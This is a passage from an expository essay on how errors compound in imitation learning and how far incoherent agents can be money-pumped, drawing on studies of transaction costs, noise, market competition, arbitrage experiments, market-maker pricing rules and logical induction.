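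Kääriäinen published a less drastic example in 2006. A program learns to predict each item in a sequence from the correct previous item, but when it runs alone it must use its own previous answer. One mistake can then make all the following answers wrong until another mistake reverses it. With an error rate of 0.001, Kääriäinen's formula gives 4.7 expected mistakes in 100 answers. In a very long sequence, about half of the answers are wrong.

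### What happens when errors can be repaired

The squared growth depends on one mistake damaging the rest of the run. Ross and colleagues measure this damage by supposing that the expert takes over immediately after the mistake. The most that a single mistake can then add to the total cost is *r*. The value of *r* is small if the car can return to the middle of the road in a few moments, but it may be as large as *n* if the car has fallen off a cliff.

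The total expected loss is at most *rεn*. The proof starts with a run in which the expert makes every decision. The program then makes the first decision, then the first two, and so on until it makes all *n*. Each change gives the program one more decision, and the expert makes all the later ones. The program gets that added decision wrong with probability *ε*, and a mistake adds at most *r* to the loss, so each of the *n* changes adds at most *rε* to the expected loss.

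If a mistake causes a loss of one unit on each of three decisions before the expert repairs it, *r* is 3. With the same *ε* of 0.001, the program loses at most 0.3 units over 100 decisions, compared with about 5 if it never recovers. The table gives approximate expected losses for several repair times, assuming each mistake causes a loss of one unit per decision until the program repairs it.

| How long a mistake lasts | 100 decisions | 1,000 decisions | 10,000 decisions |
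|---|---|---|---|
| One decision | 0.1 | 1 | 10 |
| Three decisions | 0.3 | 3 | 30 |
| Twenty decisions | 2 | 20 | 200 |
| The rest of the run | 4.9 | 368 | 9,000 |

Over 10,000 decisions, an agent that repairs its mistakes within three decisions loses 0.3 percent of what is at stake, while one that makes mistakes at the same rate but never repairs them loses 90 percent. Bagnell suggests that the horizon in the squared formula should be how long one mistake can keep causing trouble, rather than the number of decisions. In the first three rows, this time is fixed, so the total loss grows only in proportion to *n*.

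But the program, not just the expert, must be able to repair the mistake. In the formula *rεn*, *ε* is the program's error rate in the situations its own decisions lead to, including those that follow a mistake. The steering program had a low error rate in the middle of the road and a high one at the edge. A human driver could have recovered easily from the edge, but the program couldn't, and more recordings of good driving wouldn't have taught it how.

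Ross and colleagues' solution is a training method called DAgger. The program drives, and the expert labels each situation with the correct steering without taking control. The program then learns from all the examples collected so far and drives again. After enough rounds, if the training examples remain learnable, at least one of the programs has a low error rate in the situations its own driving creates. According to Bagnell, ordinary imitation led to three or four failures per lap in the driving game, however much data the program had. With DAgger, the number quickly fell to almost zero.

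### When the length of the run stops mattering

A 2024 result by Foster, Block and Misra appears to contradict the squared growth. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) explain in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* that ordinary imitation can avoid any dependence on the number of decisions under two conditions. The learner must choose the policy that gives the recorded decisions the highest probability, and the expert's policy must be among its options.

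Suppose the learner has recordings of 10,000 runs and a million candidate policies. With 95 percent confidence, the squared Hellinger distance between the learner's runs and the expert's is at most 2 ln(1,000,000/0.05)/10,000, or about 0.0034. Hellinger distance is a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. If each whole run gets a score between 0 and 1, the learner's average score is at most the square root of 0.0034, or about 0.06, below the expert's. This bound is the same for runs of 100 decisions and runs of 10,000.

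The two results are consistent because they hold different things constant. Ross and Bagnell fix the error per decision and make the run longer. The newer result fixes the number of recorded runs, and longer runs contain more decisions to learn from. If the same policy applies throughout, the learner can use all of these decisions to reduce its error per decision. A learner that needed a separate rule for every step could lose this advantage because it would have many more candidate policies. The newer result also concerns the score for a whole run. If every decision is worth up to one unit, losing a constant share of that score still means a total loss proportional to *n*.

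The second condition often fails in practice. A small model may be unable to represent everything that a more capable one does. Rohatgi and colleagues found that the dependence on the horizon returns in such cases. They give an example in which the best available policy is close to the expert, but the usual training method chooses one whose squared distance from the expert is larger by a factor of order *n*, the number of decisions. If the best squared distance is 0.0001, the chosen policy's can be around 0.01 for 100 decisions and near its maximum for 10,000.

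This matters for language models because they learn to predict each token (a word or part of a word) from the ones before it, which is a form of imitation. Some researchers, including Yann LeCun, have suggested that accumulating errors are a fundamental limitation of such models. Rohatgi and colleagues' answer is mixed:

- The recorded runs contain enough information to keep the factor constant, but the known method for doing so is impractical.
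- Any method that trains by adding up a separate loss for each token must have a factor of at least order *n* in the worst case. A modified version of the usual method comes close to achieving this.
- Even for a simple class of models, no fast algorithm can make the factor grow much more slowly than a power of *n*, if a standard assumption in cryptography holds. When there are only two possible tokens, a fast algorithm can divide the factor by any fixed number.

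These are statements about the hardest cases, and they don't predict how quickly errors accumulate in a particular language model on a long task.

Missing information can also keep a learner from copying the expert exactly. Song, Rohatgi and colleagues (2025), in *To Distill or Decide?*, studied simulated robots that see only images but learn from an expert that also knows details such as their exact speed. They proved an upper limit on the loss, based on the chance that the robot's best guess about its true situation is wrong, summed over all the steps. If this chance is 0.1 percent at each of 100 steps, and the robot makes the best use of everything it has seen, it loses at most 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. In simulations of walking and running, imitation became less competitive with learning by trial and error as more noise was added to the robots' movements. It sometimes helped to train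 the expert with more noise than the robots faced in their real task.

### Errors that multiply at every step

The squared formula treats a decision as either right or wrong. A robot's choice of angle or force is nearly always slightly wrong, so the important question is whether the error grows. If the error doubles at each step, it grows from one millionth to more than 1 in 20 steps.

*Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) contrasts this kind of continuous control with problems with a limited set of separate actions, where errors accumulate more mildly. It cites a 2025 proof by Simchowitz and colleagues that no change in the learning procedure can rule out exponential growth of errors in continuous control. The remaining options are to collect different data or change how the robot uses what it has learned.

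One such change is action chunking, in which the robot chooses several actions at once and carries them out before looking again. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) proves that an error can grow as fast as 2*ⁿ* over *n* steps if the robot chooses each action from its current state alone. If it chooses *k* actions at a time and imitates the expert well over the whole chunk, the growth is at most of order (*k* + 1)^(*n*/*k*). With *k* = 10, that is about 27 percent per step instead of 100 percent, so the error of one millionth would take about 58 steps to reach 1.

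Looking less often helps because a robot that reacts to its current state also reacts to the results of its own mistakes, while one in the middle of a chunk of actions doesn't. The same paper shows that a robot gets exactly the same reduction if it looks at every step but bases its action on an earlier state.

The 2*ⁿ* result describes what can happen in an unfavorable system, but in many systems errors do less harm. In a stable system, such as a car whose steering tends to straighten itself, small deviations shrink, so the errors need not multiply.

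## Transaction costs, noise and few opportunities

An agent that compounds its own errors can lose money without anyone exploiting it, but a money pump requires a partner who finds the exploitation worthwhile. So far, we have assumed that this partner pays no transaction costs, knows exactly where the agent's mistake lies, and never runs out of trades to offer.

### Costs per trade and start-up costs

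Let *λ* again be the largest average payment per trade around any cycle of swaps. If each trade costs the exploiter *c* in fees, time or effort, its profit falls to *λ* − *c* per trade. The average for every cycle falls by the same amount, so the best cycle to repeat doesn't change. But once *c* reaches *λ*, no cycle is profitable, however many times the exploiter repeats it. With a *λ* of 1 cent and a cost of 1.1 cents per trade, an exploiter would lose $10 over 10,000 trades.

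When *c* is less than *λ*, a cost that the exploiter pays only once only delays its profit. For example, the exploiter might have to spend $50 working out the agent's preferences before the first trade. If *λ* is 1 cent and *c* is 0.4 cents, it earns 0.6 cents per trade and recovers the $50 after about 8,333 trades. The delay becomes very long as *c* approaches *λ*, as the table shows for a *λ* of 1 cent.

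| Cost per trade | Exploiter's profit per trade | Trades needed to recover $50 | Net profit after 100,000 trades |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 cent | 5,000 | $950 |
| 0.4 cents | 0.6 cents | 8,333 | $550 |
| 0.9 cents | 0.1 cents | 50,000 | $50 |
| 0.99 cents | 0.01 cents | 500,000 | −$40 |
| 1 cent | Nothing | Never | −$50 |

An exploiter who finds 100 agents with the same inconsistency can divide the $50 among them, and then needs only 84 trades with each.

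Start-up costs may explain why money pumps are hard to find in everyday life. In the forum thread *Real-world examples of money-pumping?*, one commenter argues that people notice a pump after a few rounds and change their behavior, so the exploiter has to recover the cost of finding the cycle in those few rounds. At 0.6 cents per trade, 30 trades bring in 18 cents. A possible exception, also from the thread, is people who take out an expensive payday loan every month for years, when spending a little less for a few months would mean they never needed the loan again. These customers come to the lender, who hardly has to search for them. A fee of $30 a month would come to $3,600 over ten years.

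If the agent pays the transaction cost and takes it into account, it will offer the exploiter *c* less for each swap, so the exploiter again earns *λ* − *c*. Whoever pays, the agent loses *λ* per trade as long as the pump runs. In the example, it loses one cent, of which 0.6 cents go to the exploiter and 0.4 cents cover the cost. A small transaction cost therefore reduces the exploiter's profit without reducing the agent's loss. It protects the agent only if it is large enough to stop the trading.

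An agent that overlooks the transaction cost loses even more. If each swap takes 0.4 cents' worth of its time and it doesn't count that time, it pays the exploiter the full cent and loses 1.4 cents per swap, or $140 over 10,000 swaps. No cost of this kind can stop the money pump, because neither party takes it into account.

### Preferences too weak to pay for

The forum post *Intransitive Preferences You Can't Pump* proposes another limit. An agent might prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, but so weakly that it wouldn't pay anything for any of the swaps. Gustafsson's solution for weak preferences was to ask for a small chance of a payment instead of a smaller payment. The post replies that someone has to generate that chance physically, for example by flipping coins, and that some probabilities are too small for anyone to generate. If the agent's preferences are too weak for it to accept even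 the smallest chance of a payment that anyone could arrange, nobody can pump it.

This seems correct, but it protects only agents that had almost nothing to lose. A commenter suggests the agent could promise to pay $1 if a cheap lottery ticket wins, which has a one-in-a-billion chance according to the reply. An agent that accepted this price on 10,000 swaps would lose a thousandth of a cent on average. The agent in the post refuses even that, so it loses even less money. The post concedes that such an agent is almost indistinguishable from one that doesn't care which item it has.

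According to the discussion, the agent would go around the cycle any number of times for free if there were no transaction costs. In practice there are some. An agent that counted its time would refuse the first swap, since any cost at all outweighs a preference this weak. An agent that ignored its time could waste nearly three hours on 10,000 one-second swaps, and nobody would profit.

### Noise that hides an edge

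An exploiter who doesn't already know about an agent's error has to find it in the results, where chance can hide it. Consider again the agent that sells $1 tickets for 50 cents on an event with a probability of 0.52. The buyer gains 2 cents per ticket on average, but any single ticket wins or loses 50 cents, so the standard deviation *σ* is 50 cents. After *n* bets, the average gain has a standard deviation of *σ*/√*n*. For an edge of *δ* to be two standard deviations above zero, the number of bets must be

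*n* = (2*σ*/*δ*)² = (2 × 0.5/0.02)² = 2,500.

Even then, the exploiter has only about a 50% chance of seeing a result that clear, because the observed average falls below its expected value about half the time. Halving the error quadruples the number of bets needed. An error of 0.001 would take a million bets to detect.

This wait is another start-up cost. If the exploiter watches the first 2,500 events without betting, it gives up about $50 of the $200 it could have expected from 10,000 bets. It could instead bet while it learns, which costs nothing on average if the agent's prices are never worse than fair to the exploiter. An exploiter using a Dutch book doesn't need to wait.

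Over 10,000 bets, an error smaller than about 0.01 usually can't be detected from the results alone, but an error just under 0.01 still costs the agent nearly $100. In general, an error at the limit of detection costs 2*σ*√*n* over *n* bets, so the largest loss that can go undetected grows with the square root of the number of bets.

A poker program from 2015 shows how large a hidden loss can become. In *Heads-up Limit Hold'em Poker is Solved*, Bowling, Burch and colleagues computed a nearly perfect strategy for a two-player form of poker with fixed bet sizes. They calculated that the best possible opponent could win an average of 0.986 thousandths of a big blind (the unit of stakes) per game from it. The result of a single game has a standard deviation of about 5 big blinds.

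To decide whether this was good enough, they imagined someone who plays 200 games an hour, 12 hours a day, every day for 70 years, and never makes a mistake against the program. That is about 61 million games. At the 95 percent confidence level, the smallest weakness such a lifetime could reveal is

1.64 × 5/√61,320,000 ≈ 0.00105 big blinds per game.

The program's weakness is just below this, so Bowling and colleagues called the game "essentially" solved.

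In that lifetime, though, the program would lose about 60,000 big blinds on average, or $600,000 if the big blind were $10. The standard deviation of the total is about 39,000 big blinds, so the program would finish ahead about 6 percent of the time. Over 10,000 games, the expected loss is about 10 big blinds, while luck typically moves the result by 500.

Noise can hide a loss without making it smaller, and it protects the program only against opponents who have to learn from results. Bowling and colleagues found the weakness by calculating the best reply to the program's full strategy, not by playing millions of games. An exploiter with access to the full strategy could do the same.

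### Noise that an exploiter can harvest

An exploiter can also profit from random errors. Suppose an agent has coherent preferences but mistakenly accepts 1 percent of offers to pay $1 for something worthless. An exploiter who can make 10,000 offers for free will make about 100 sales and collect about $100. That averages one cent per offer, the same as a money pump with a *λ* of 1 cent, and the total also grows in proportion to the number of offers. The exploiter doesn't need to know which offers the agent will accept.

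The exploiter's profit here depends heavily on whether the cost falls on offers or on completed trades. If each offer costs a cent, the exploiter earns nothing, because it also pays for the 9,900 refusals. A fee of 10 cents on each sale would still leave it with $90.

The exploiter would also try different prices. If the agent accepts 1 percent of offers at $1 but only 0.3 percent at $2, raising the price lowers the exploiter's average income from 1 cent per offer to 0.6 cents. But some slips, such as pressing the wrong button, have nothing to do with the price. If the agent makes that kind of error on 1 percent of offers, the exploiter would ask for everything the agent owns and expect to get it after about 100 offers. Limiting the size of any single payment would protect this agent much better than slightly reducing its error rate.

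An agent whose valuations are right on average can still lose money. Suppose an item is worth 50 cents, and the agent values it at 48 cents half the time and 52 cents the other half, and will buy or sell at its current valuation. Someone who trades with it at random times breaks even on average. An exploiter who can see the current valuation buys at 48 cents and sells at 52 cents, gaining 2 cents on every trade. The agent's errors cancel out only if nobody uses them to time trades. The agent can protect itself by selling only at 2 cents above its valuation and buying only at 2 cents below, but it would then miss some trades that would have benefited both sides.

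Ordinary sellers can profit from buyers' random errors without targeting particular buyers. In *The Impact of Competition on Prices with Numerous Firms*, Gabaix, Laibson and colleagues (2016) model buyers who choose between many identical products but misjudge the value of each by a random amount. Each buyer picks the product that looks best, which is the one they overrate most. Its seller can charge a mark-up of roughly the difference between how good it looks and how good the next best one looks. Adding sellers shrinks this difference, but slowly. If the errors are normally distributed, the mark-up falls in proportion to 1/√(ln *n*) for *n* firms, so going from 10 firms to 1,000 cuts it by less than half.

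The result depends on how common large errors are. David Laibson's lecture notes, *Behavioral Agents in General Equilibrium* (2018), compare normally distributed errors with errors spread evenly over a fixed range. With a million firms, the mark-up is still 32 percent of its ten-firm level if the errors are normally distributed, but only a hundred-thousandth of that level if they are evenly spread. In both cases the mark-up is proportional to the size of the errors, so sellers have a reason to keep their products confusing.

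### Whether competition protects the agent

An exploiter also needs opportunities to trade. If an agent meets an exploiter in only 1 of every 100 decisions, it loses $1 over 10,000 decisions to a pump with a *λ* of 1 cent, instead of $100. The loss still grows in proportion to the number of decisions, unless the opportunities eventually run out. Rare meetings do more to discourage an exploiter with start-up costs, because the 8,333 trades needed to recover $50 would take about 833,000 decisions.

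Competition among exploiters gives economists a stronger reason to expect few opportunities. Laibson gives the example of someone who believes that eating an apple will save their life, and would pay $10 million for one. The mistake costs them nothing, because shops sell apples to everyone at the same price. But if the person believes that only apples from one particular farm will work, and the farmer knows it, the mistake can cost them a fortune.

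In *Safety in Markets*, Laibson and Yariv (2007) model consumers who may have inconsistent preferences over time and any beliefs about their own future behavior. A Dutch book is a series of trades that leaves a consumer with strictly less than they started with. Laibson and Yariv prove that no consumer is subject to one in a competitive equilibrium, although a monopolist could exploit the same consumers.

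Laibson's notes give a three-day example. A consumer starts with 3 units of goods for day 1, 2 for day 2 and 1 for day 3. The value of each day is the logarithm of what the consumer has that day, and each later day counts half as much as the current one. On day 1, the consumer weights days 2 and 3 equally, so wants to divide goods evenly between them. On day 2, day 3 counts only half as much as day 2, so the consumer wants to move goods back to day 2. The consumer is naive and doesn't expect this change of mind.

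A monopolist makes one offer on each of the first two days, just good enough for the consumer to accept. Competing traders have to offer fair prices.

| Goods held for each day | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 3 | 2 | 1 | 6 |
| Monopolist, after the first trade | 2.91 | 1.46 | 1.46 | 5.83 |
| Monopolist, after the second trade | 2.91 | 1.84 | 0.92 | 5.67 |
| Competition, after the first trade | 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 6 |
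| Competition, after the second trade | 3 | 2 | 1 | 6 |

The monopolist takes nearly 6 percent of the consumer's goods, leaving the consumer less for every day. Under competition, the consumer also makes pointless trades and then reverses them, but ends up with the same goods it started with. A consumer who foresaw the change of mind would lose nothing, even to the monopolist.

The round trip is harmless only if trading is free. In an earlier version of the paper, Yariv and Laibson (2004) found that transaction costs make Dutch books plausible again, but only for agents that misjudge their own future behavior. In the example, if each trade costs 0.05 units, the naive consumer still makes both trades, because it would pay up to about 0.17 units for the first and 0.16 for the second. It ends up 0.1 units poorer, even though no trader has exploited it. Transaction costs that stop a deliberate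 exploiter can therefore still cause a loss when the agent trades back and forth on its own.

Competition doesn't prevent other kinds of loss. In another of Laibson's examples, the consumer starts with 2.5, 2 and 1.5 units and trades at fair prices until it has 3, 2 and 1. The total is still 6, so there is no Dutch book. But on each of the three days, the consumer prefers the starting allocation to the final one.

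Hidden charges can survive competition as well. Suppose a bank account costs $100 a year to provide, and half the customers don't notice that they will pay $90 in extra fees. The others avoid the fees with $20 worth of effort. Competition pushes the price of the account down to $55, where banks break even. Careless customers then pay $145, while careful ones bear a total of $75, including their effort. A rival could advertise an account with no hidden fees for $100, but customers who learned about the fees from the advertisement would do better to stay with their old bank and avoid them. The rival therefore has no reason to advertise, and careless customers keep paying $45 a year more than the account costs to provide.

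The bank's figures are invented, but Laibson cites an experiment with real buyers. Hossain and Morgan ran 80 auctions on eBay and varied the shipping charge, which bidders could easily overlook. The average revenue was $7.54 with free shipping and $10.14 with a $3.99 shipping charge, including the charge, so buyers paid an average of $2.60 more when shipping was charged separately.

Rubinstein and Spiegler (2008), in *Money Pumps in the Market*, describe a market that does exploit its traders. Their agents ask one previous buyer of a lottery ticket about the result, and buy a ticket if that person was happy with it. Suppose a $1 ticket pays $1.10 half the time and nothing otherwise. It is worth 55 cents on average, but half the people who ask will hear from a winner and buy. Out of every 100 people, 50 buy and together lose about $22.50. Rubinstein and Spiegler show that speculative trading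 in an asset with no intrinsic value can exploit traders in the same way.

The two results are compatible because they concern different mistakes. Laibson and Yariv's consumers can be wrong about what they will do later, while Rubinstein and Spiegler's traders are wrong about what they are buying, which is closer to miscalibration. Competition can give buyers a fair price for something they understand, but it doesn't stop people from wanting a worthless asset.

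### When exploiters compete on speed

Competition protects an agent only if exploiters compete by offering it better terms. In stock markets, they often compete on speed instead. When the price of a share changes on one exchange, quotes on other exchanges are briefly out of date. Fast traders race to trade at the old quotes, while the traders who posted those quotes race to cancel them.

*Quantifying the high-frequency trading "arms race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021) measured these races using nine weeks of messages from the London Stock Exchange. The messages include failed attempts to trade or cancel, so they show who lost each race as well as who won. Each share in the FTSE 100, an index of the largest British companies, had an average of 537 races a day. The winner was most often ahead by 5 to 10 millionths of a second.

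The average race was worth only about £2, but races in a single company's shares added up to more than £1,000 a day. Six firms won 82 percent of the races. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that such races are worth about $5 billion a year in stock markets worldwide.

A trader with an outdated quote loses the same £2 whichever firm wins the race. Competition between the fast firms mainly affects how much they spend on microwave links and on computers close to the exchange. Ordinary investors pay part of the cost, because traders who expect to lose some races post less generous prices. Aquilina and colleagues calculate that investors' trading costs would fall by 17 percent if exchanges eliminated the races, for example by collecting orders for a short time and processing them together.

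### Currency triangles

Currency markets offer something very similar to the pump with three postcards. Suppose a trader can get 1.2065 dollars for a euro and 115.72 yen for a dollar, and can buy a euro for 139.60 yen. The trader can then turn 10 million euros into 12.065 million dollars, then about 1,396 million yen, and finally 10,001,159 euros. The profit of 1,159 euros is just over one basis point (a hundredth of a percent).

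*The Mirage of Triangular Arbitrage in the Spot Foreign Exchange Market* (Fenn, Howison and colleagues, 2008) reports 10,018 triangular arbitrage opportunities involving the euro, the dollar and the Swiss franc in four weeks of second-by-second prices from October 2005. About 60 percent lasted a second or less, and 94 percent were worth less than one basis point, or $100 on a million-dollar trade.

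Earlier studies had made the market look much easier to exploit. One, by Aiba and colleagues, found opportunities about 6.4 percent of the time in 1999, some lasting around 1,000 seconds. But it used indicative quotes, which show only roughly what price a bank would offer, while Fenn and colleagues used prices at which a trader could actually have dealt.

They then simulated a trader who stakes a million euros on every opportunity in the triangle with the yen, more than 17,000 times in four weeks. If every trade succeeded, the trader would make just under 400,000 euros. Three limits reduce this:

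- Fees of about 6 euros per triangle add up to 102,000 euros, a quarter of the profit.
- A trader who completes two of the three exchanges but misses the other is left with unwanted currency. Reversing the position costs about 1.5 basis points, several times the usual gain. Even without fees, the trader has to complete about 80 percent of the triangles to break even.
- The full million euros may not be available at the quoted price.

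In a more favorable version, the trader completes every triangle that lasts longer than a second and 80 percent of the rest. This yields about 100,000 euros, roughly enough to cover the fees. Fenn and colleagues consider even that success rate unrealistic, because many other traders compete for the same opportunities. They conclude that a trader couldn't profit from these triangles for long without being faster than nearly everyone else.

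Faster trading also made the opportunities rarer. In comparable weeks, the number in the yen triangle fell from 4,220 in 2003 to 2,963 in 2005, and the share lasting less than a second rose from 40 to 62 percent. But trading creates opportunities too. More appeared in the busiest hours of the day, when prices moved more often, although they disappeared sooner.

### Prediction markets

On the prediction market Polymarket, people trade "yes" and "no" tickets on future events. A "yes" ticket pays $1 if the event happens, and a "no" ticket pays $1 if it doesn't. If exactly one of several candidates will win, a full set of "yes" tickets pays $1, so anyone who buys the set for less makes a certain profit. With three candidates, a full set of "no" tickets pays $2, because two candidates will lose.

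Market prices can be inconsistent even when every trader is coherent. One person might pay 55 cents for "yes" while another pays 50 cents for "no" on the same event. One of them will win $1, but together they paid $1.05, so the market as a whole is open to a Dutch book and its traders lose 5 cents between them.

Saguillo, Ghafouri and colleagues (2025), in *Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest*, studied Polymarket markets that closed between April 2024 and April 2025, a period that included the US presidential election. Prices were inconsistent at some point in 7,051 of about 17,200 individual events and in 662 of the 1,578 markets with several outcomes. They estimate that traders made $39.6 million from such inconsistencies. The most successful account made $2.0 million in 4,049 transactions, or nearly $500 each. Polymarket charged no fee per trade at the time, so *c* was close to zero.

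Yet traders collected only about 1 percent of what Saguillo and colleagues estimated was available on individual election events. That estimate assumes someone could buy every existing ticket at the quoted price, which no one could have done.

Even the $39.6 million may be much too high as a measure of guaranteed profit. Gebele, Mutzel and Matthes (2026), in *Executable Arbitrage and Market Efficiency in Prediction Markets*, applied stricter criteria to the same twelve months and found $291,424, less than a hundredth as much. There are several reasons for the difference:

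- Saguillo and colleagues combined trades by the same account that could be up to about an hour apart. Gebele and colleagues required the trader to complete the set within ten minutes, or to buy tickets and convert them through Polymarket's own exchange mechanism within about ten seconds.
- Saguillo and colleagues allowed traders to leave out unlikely outcomes and estimated what the missing tickets would have cost.
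- Gebele and colleagues left out "yes" and "no" pairs on a single event, which made up $10.6 million of the earlier total. Polymarket matches both kinds of ticket in one combined order book. In a week of data with 308 million messages, the two sides disagreed only 20 times, apparently because of technical glitches.

Someone who buys "yes" at noon and "no" half an hour later, after the price has moved, may simply have made a lucky bet. The stricter figure is therefore probably the better estimate of sure losses, though it leaves out anyone who put together a full set more slowly.

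Competition seems to have reduced the profits further. Until July 2024, the median profit on a conversion was about $1. It fell to about 20 cents in late 2024 and 2025, and to about 8 cents by early 2026. More of the conversions also lost money. Gebele and colleagues caution that the mix of markets changed over this period.

Their data also point to another cost, which is how long a trade ties up the exploiter's money. Polymarket lets traders exchange "no" tickets for cash and "yes" tickets on the remaining outcomes before the event is decided. They can't make the reverse exchange, so someone who buys a cheap full set of "yes" tickets generally has to wait for the result. In a sample of order books from April and May 2026, Gebele and colleagues found 2,098 episodes of profitable mispricing on the "yes" side and only 36 on the "no" side.

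The waiting time probably explains much of this gap. A set that costs 98 cents and pays $1 next week is a bargain, but if the result is a year away, the return is only 2 percent and a savings account may pay more. Many of the mispricings lasted long enough to use. Of the 624 episodes whose duration Gebele and colleagues examined, 366 lasted at least 50 minutes.

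## Agents that learn from their losses

Transaction costs and competition limit what an exploiter can take from an agent, and the agent can also limit it by changing its own behavior. If each loss makes later losses smaller or rarer, the agent's total loss can level off or grow only slowly, even if the agent stays inconsistent throughout a run.

### People in arbitrage experiments

In *How Bad Is Incoherence?* (2016), Arkes, Gigerenzer and Hertwig searched the research literature for people who had lost money through incoherence. Their search for money pumps found 107 articles. None of them showed a person repeatedly losing money because of intransitive choices, such as preferences that form a cycle. They don't report how many of the 107 studies had tried to produce such a case.

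They also found 1,036 articles on preference reversal and a related consistency rule. In a preference reversal, people choose one gamble over another but put a higher price on the one they rejected. Suppose someone chooses gamble A over gamble B, but prices A at $3 and B at $5. An experimenter can sell them B for $5, let them swap it for A, and buy A back for $3. That person ends up with neither gamble and $2 poorer.

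Only four of these articles tested whether people lose money in this way. In all four studies, the experimenters used such trades, which they call arbitrage, against participants who reversed their preferences. Arkes and colleagues report these results:

| Study | What happened under arbitrage |
|---|---|
| Berg, Dickhaut and O'Brien (1985) | Reversals, already infrequent, were as common as before, but the average cost of each fell by 39 percent |
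| Chu and Chu (1990) | Reversals fell from 39 to 5 after at most two transactions. In a group with no limit on transactions, they fell from 55 to 1 after three |
| Cherry, Crocker and Shogren (2003) | The reversal rate started at 33 percent, halved after three rounds and was below 5 percent after the ninth |
| Cherry and Shogren (2007) | After three rounds, only 2 of 54 participants still reversed their preferences |

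The 2003 figures are consistent with a reversal rate that halves every three rounds. If the rate kept falling at that pace, a participant would reverse their preferences about 1.6 times in total, however long the trading lasted. At $2 per reversal, they would lose $3.20, while someone who never learned would lose about $6,600 over 10,000 rounds. But a few rounds can't show whether the rate falls to zero. If it leveled off at 1 percent, the participant would lose about $200 over 10,000 rounds, and the loss would keep growing in proportion to the number of rounds.

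Arkes and colleagues conclude that there is little evidence that incoherence leads to losses, or that people fail to learn to avoid them. The four studies support the claim about learning, but only for one kind of inconsistency and in conditions that make learning easy, because the experimenter completes the whole cycle of trades and participants can see their money disappear. Results are more mixed when nobody carries out the arbitrage. Cox and Grether found that preference reversals became much rarer over five rounds of auctions, but Loomes, Starmer and Sugden found no decline over six rounds with real money.

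The claim that incoherence causes only small losses has weaker support. Finding only four relevant studies out of 1,036 mostly shows that few researchers have looked, and the participants in those four did lose money before they learned. Arkes and colleagues accept that a lack of evidence for losses doesn't prove that there are none. They suggest that many researchers took the losses for granted, while others may have found none and had trouble publishing that result. They also asked about 1,000 researchers for examples and received ten studies, but thought only one new one deserved a closer look. In that study, people bet as if two things could be more likely together than one of them alone, but the money was hypothetical and nobody tried to exploit them.

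They also suggest that people may lose money because their beliefs are false, whether or not those beliefs are coherent. In a study of 125 academics, almost all economists, the consistency of their beliefs about prostate cancer screening did not correlate with their accuracy.

People therefore seem to lose little to an exploiter when they can see how the trades exploit them. This is weaker evidence about inconsistencies that nobody openly exploits. The supermarket shoppers studied by Echenique, Lee and Shum, for example, had no exploiter reselling their groceries, so they had no such losses to learn from.

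### Prices that move against the trader

An agent can limit its losses without understanding its mistakes if it changes its prices after every trade. Prediction markets do this with automated market makers, programs that always offer to buy and sell tickets on an event. *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation* (Hanson, 2007) contains the best-known rule for changing the prices.

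Suppose exactly one of *N* outcomes will happen, and the market maker has sold *s*ᵢ of the usual $1 tickets on outcome *i*. It has then collected a total of *C* − *b* ln *N* dollars, where

*C* = *b* ln(e^(*s*₁/*b*) + … + e^(*s*ₙ/*b*)), summed over all *N* outcomes.

The current price of a ticket on outcome *i* is

e^(*s*ᵢ/*b*) / (e^(*s*₁/*b*) + … + e^(*s*ₙ/*b*)).

Each purchase raises the price of that ticket and lowers the others. The number *b* controls how fast the prices move. With two outcomes and a *b* of $100, the first ticket costs about 50 cents, and a trader has to buy about 220 tickets to push the price to 90 cents.

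A trader who moves the price of the eventual winner from *p* to *p*′ earns *b* ln(*p*′/*p*) dollars. Adding up the profits of all traders cancels every price except the first and the last, just as the utilities canceled in the money pump. The first price is 1/*N* and the last can't exceed 1, so the market maker loses at most *b* ln *N*. In the example, the limit is about $69, even after millions of trades. With a million possible outcomes instead of two, it would be about $1,382.

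*Complexity of Combinatorial Market Makers* (2008) notes that this rule always keeps the prices within one market consistent. But a program that runs separate markets on related questions can still be incoherent. Suppose it prices the two election tickets at 50 and 55 cents in separate markets, with a *b* of $100 in each. If those prices stayed fixed, an exploiter could take $250 over 10,000 decisions.

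With Hanson's rule, both prices fall as the program buys. After about ten pairs, the exploiter's trades have made the program coherent, because the prices are now roughly 47.5 and 52.5 cents and add up to $1. The exploiter has no more profit to make, having gained about 2.5 cents on each pair, or 25 cents in total.

Moving prices don't always limit losses. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Pari-Mutuel Information Market Design* (2009) derives the same *b* ln *N* limit for Hanson's rule, but also gives a market maker whose possible loss is unbounded. The *b* ln *N* limit assumes that the program calculates its prices correctly. Hanson's *Combinatorial Information Market Design* lists the danger of "becoming a money pump via errors in calculating probabilities" as a design problem. If a program makes the same calculation error after every trade, trading presumably won't correct it.

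More importantly, the limit applies to each question separately. Suppose the program opens a new market every day at 50 cents, each on an event with a probability of 0.52. A well-informed trader will buy about eight tickets a day, until the price reaches 52 cents, and make 8 cents on average. The program's loss grows in proportion to the number of questions, reaching $800 over 10,000 days. To avoid this, the program would have to use what it learned from earlier questions to set its opening prices. An agent that forgets everything between runs would have the same problem.

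### Logical induction

Some reasoners can't become coherent within any fixed amount of time. In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) consider one that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and revises them every day, while a slow theorem prover adds to a list of proven statements. A coherent reasoner would have to be certain of every provable statement from the start. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) point out in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* that a bookmaker who knows just one logical fact that the reasoner doesn't can make a Dutch book against it.

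Garrabrant and colleagues therefore use a weaker standard, based on traders. The reasoner has to buy and sell $1 tickets on each statement at a price set by the probability it gives that statement. A trader is a program that takes each day's prices and outputs which tickets to buy and sell. It *exploits* the reasoner if the trader's possible losses stay within a fixed limit but its possible gains have no limit. Garrabrant and colleagues calculate these gains and losses under every combination of truth values that the proofs so far have not ruled out.

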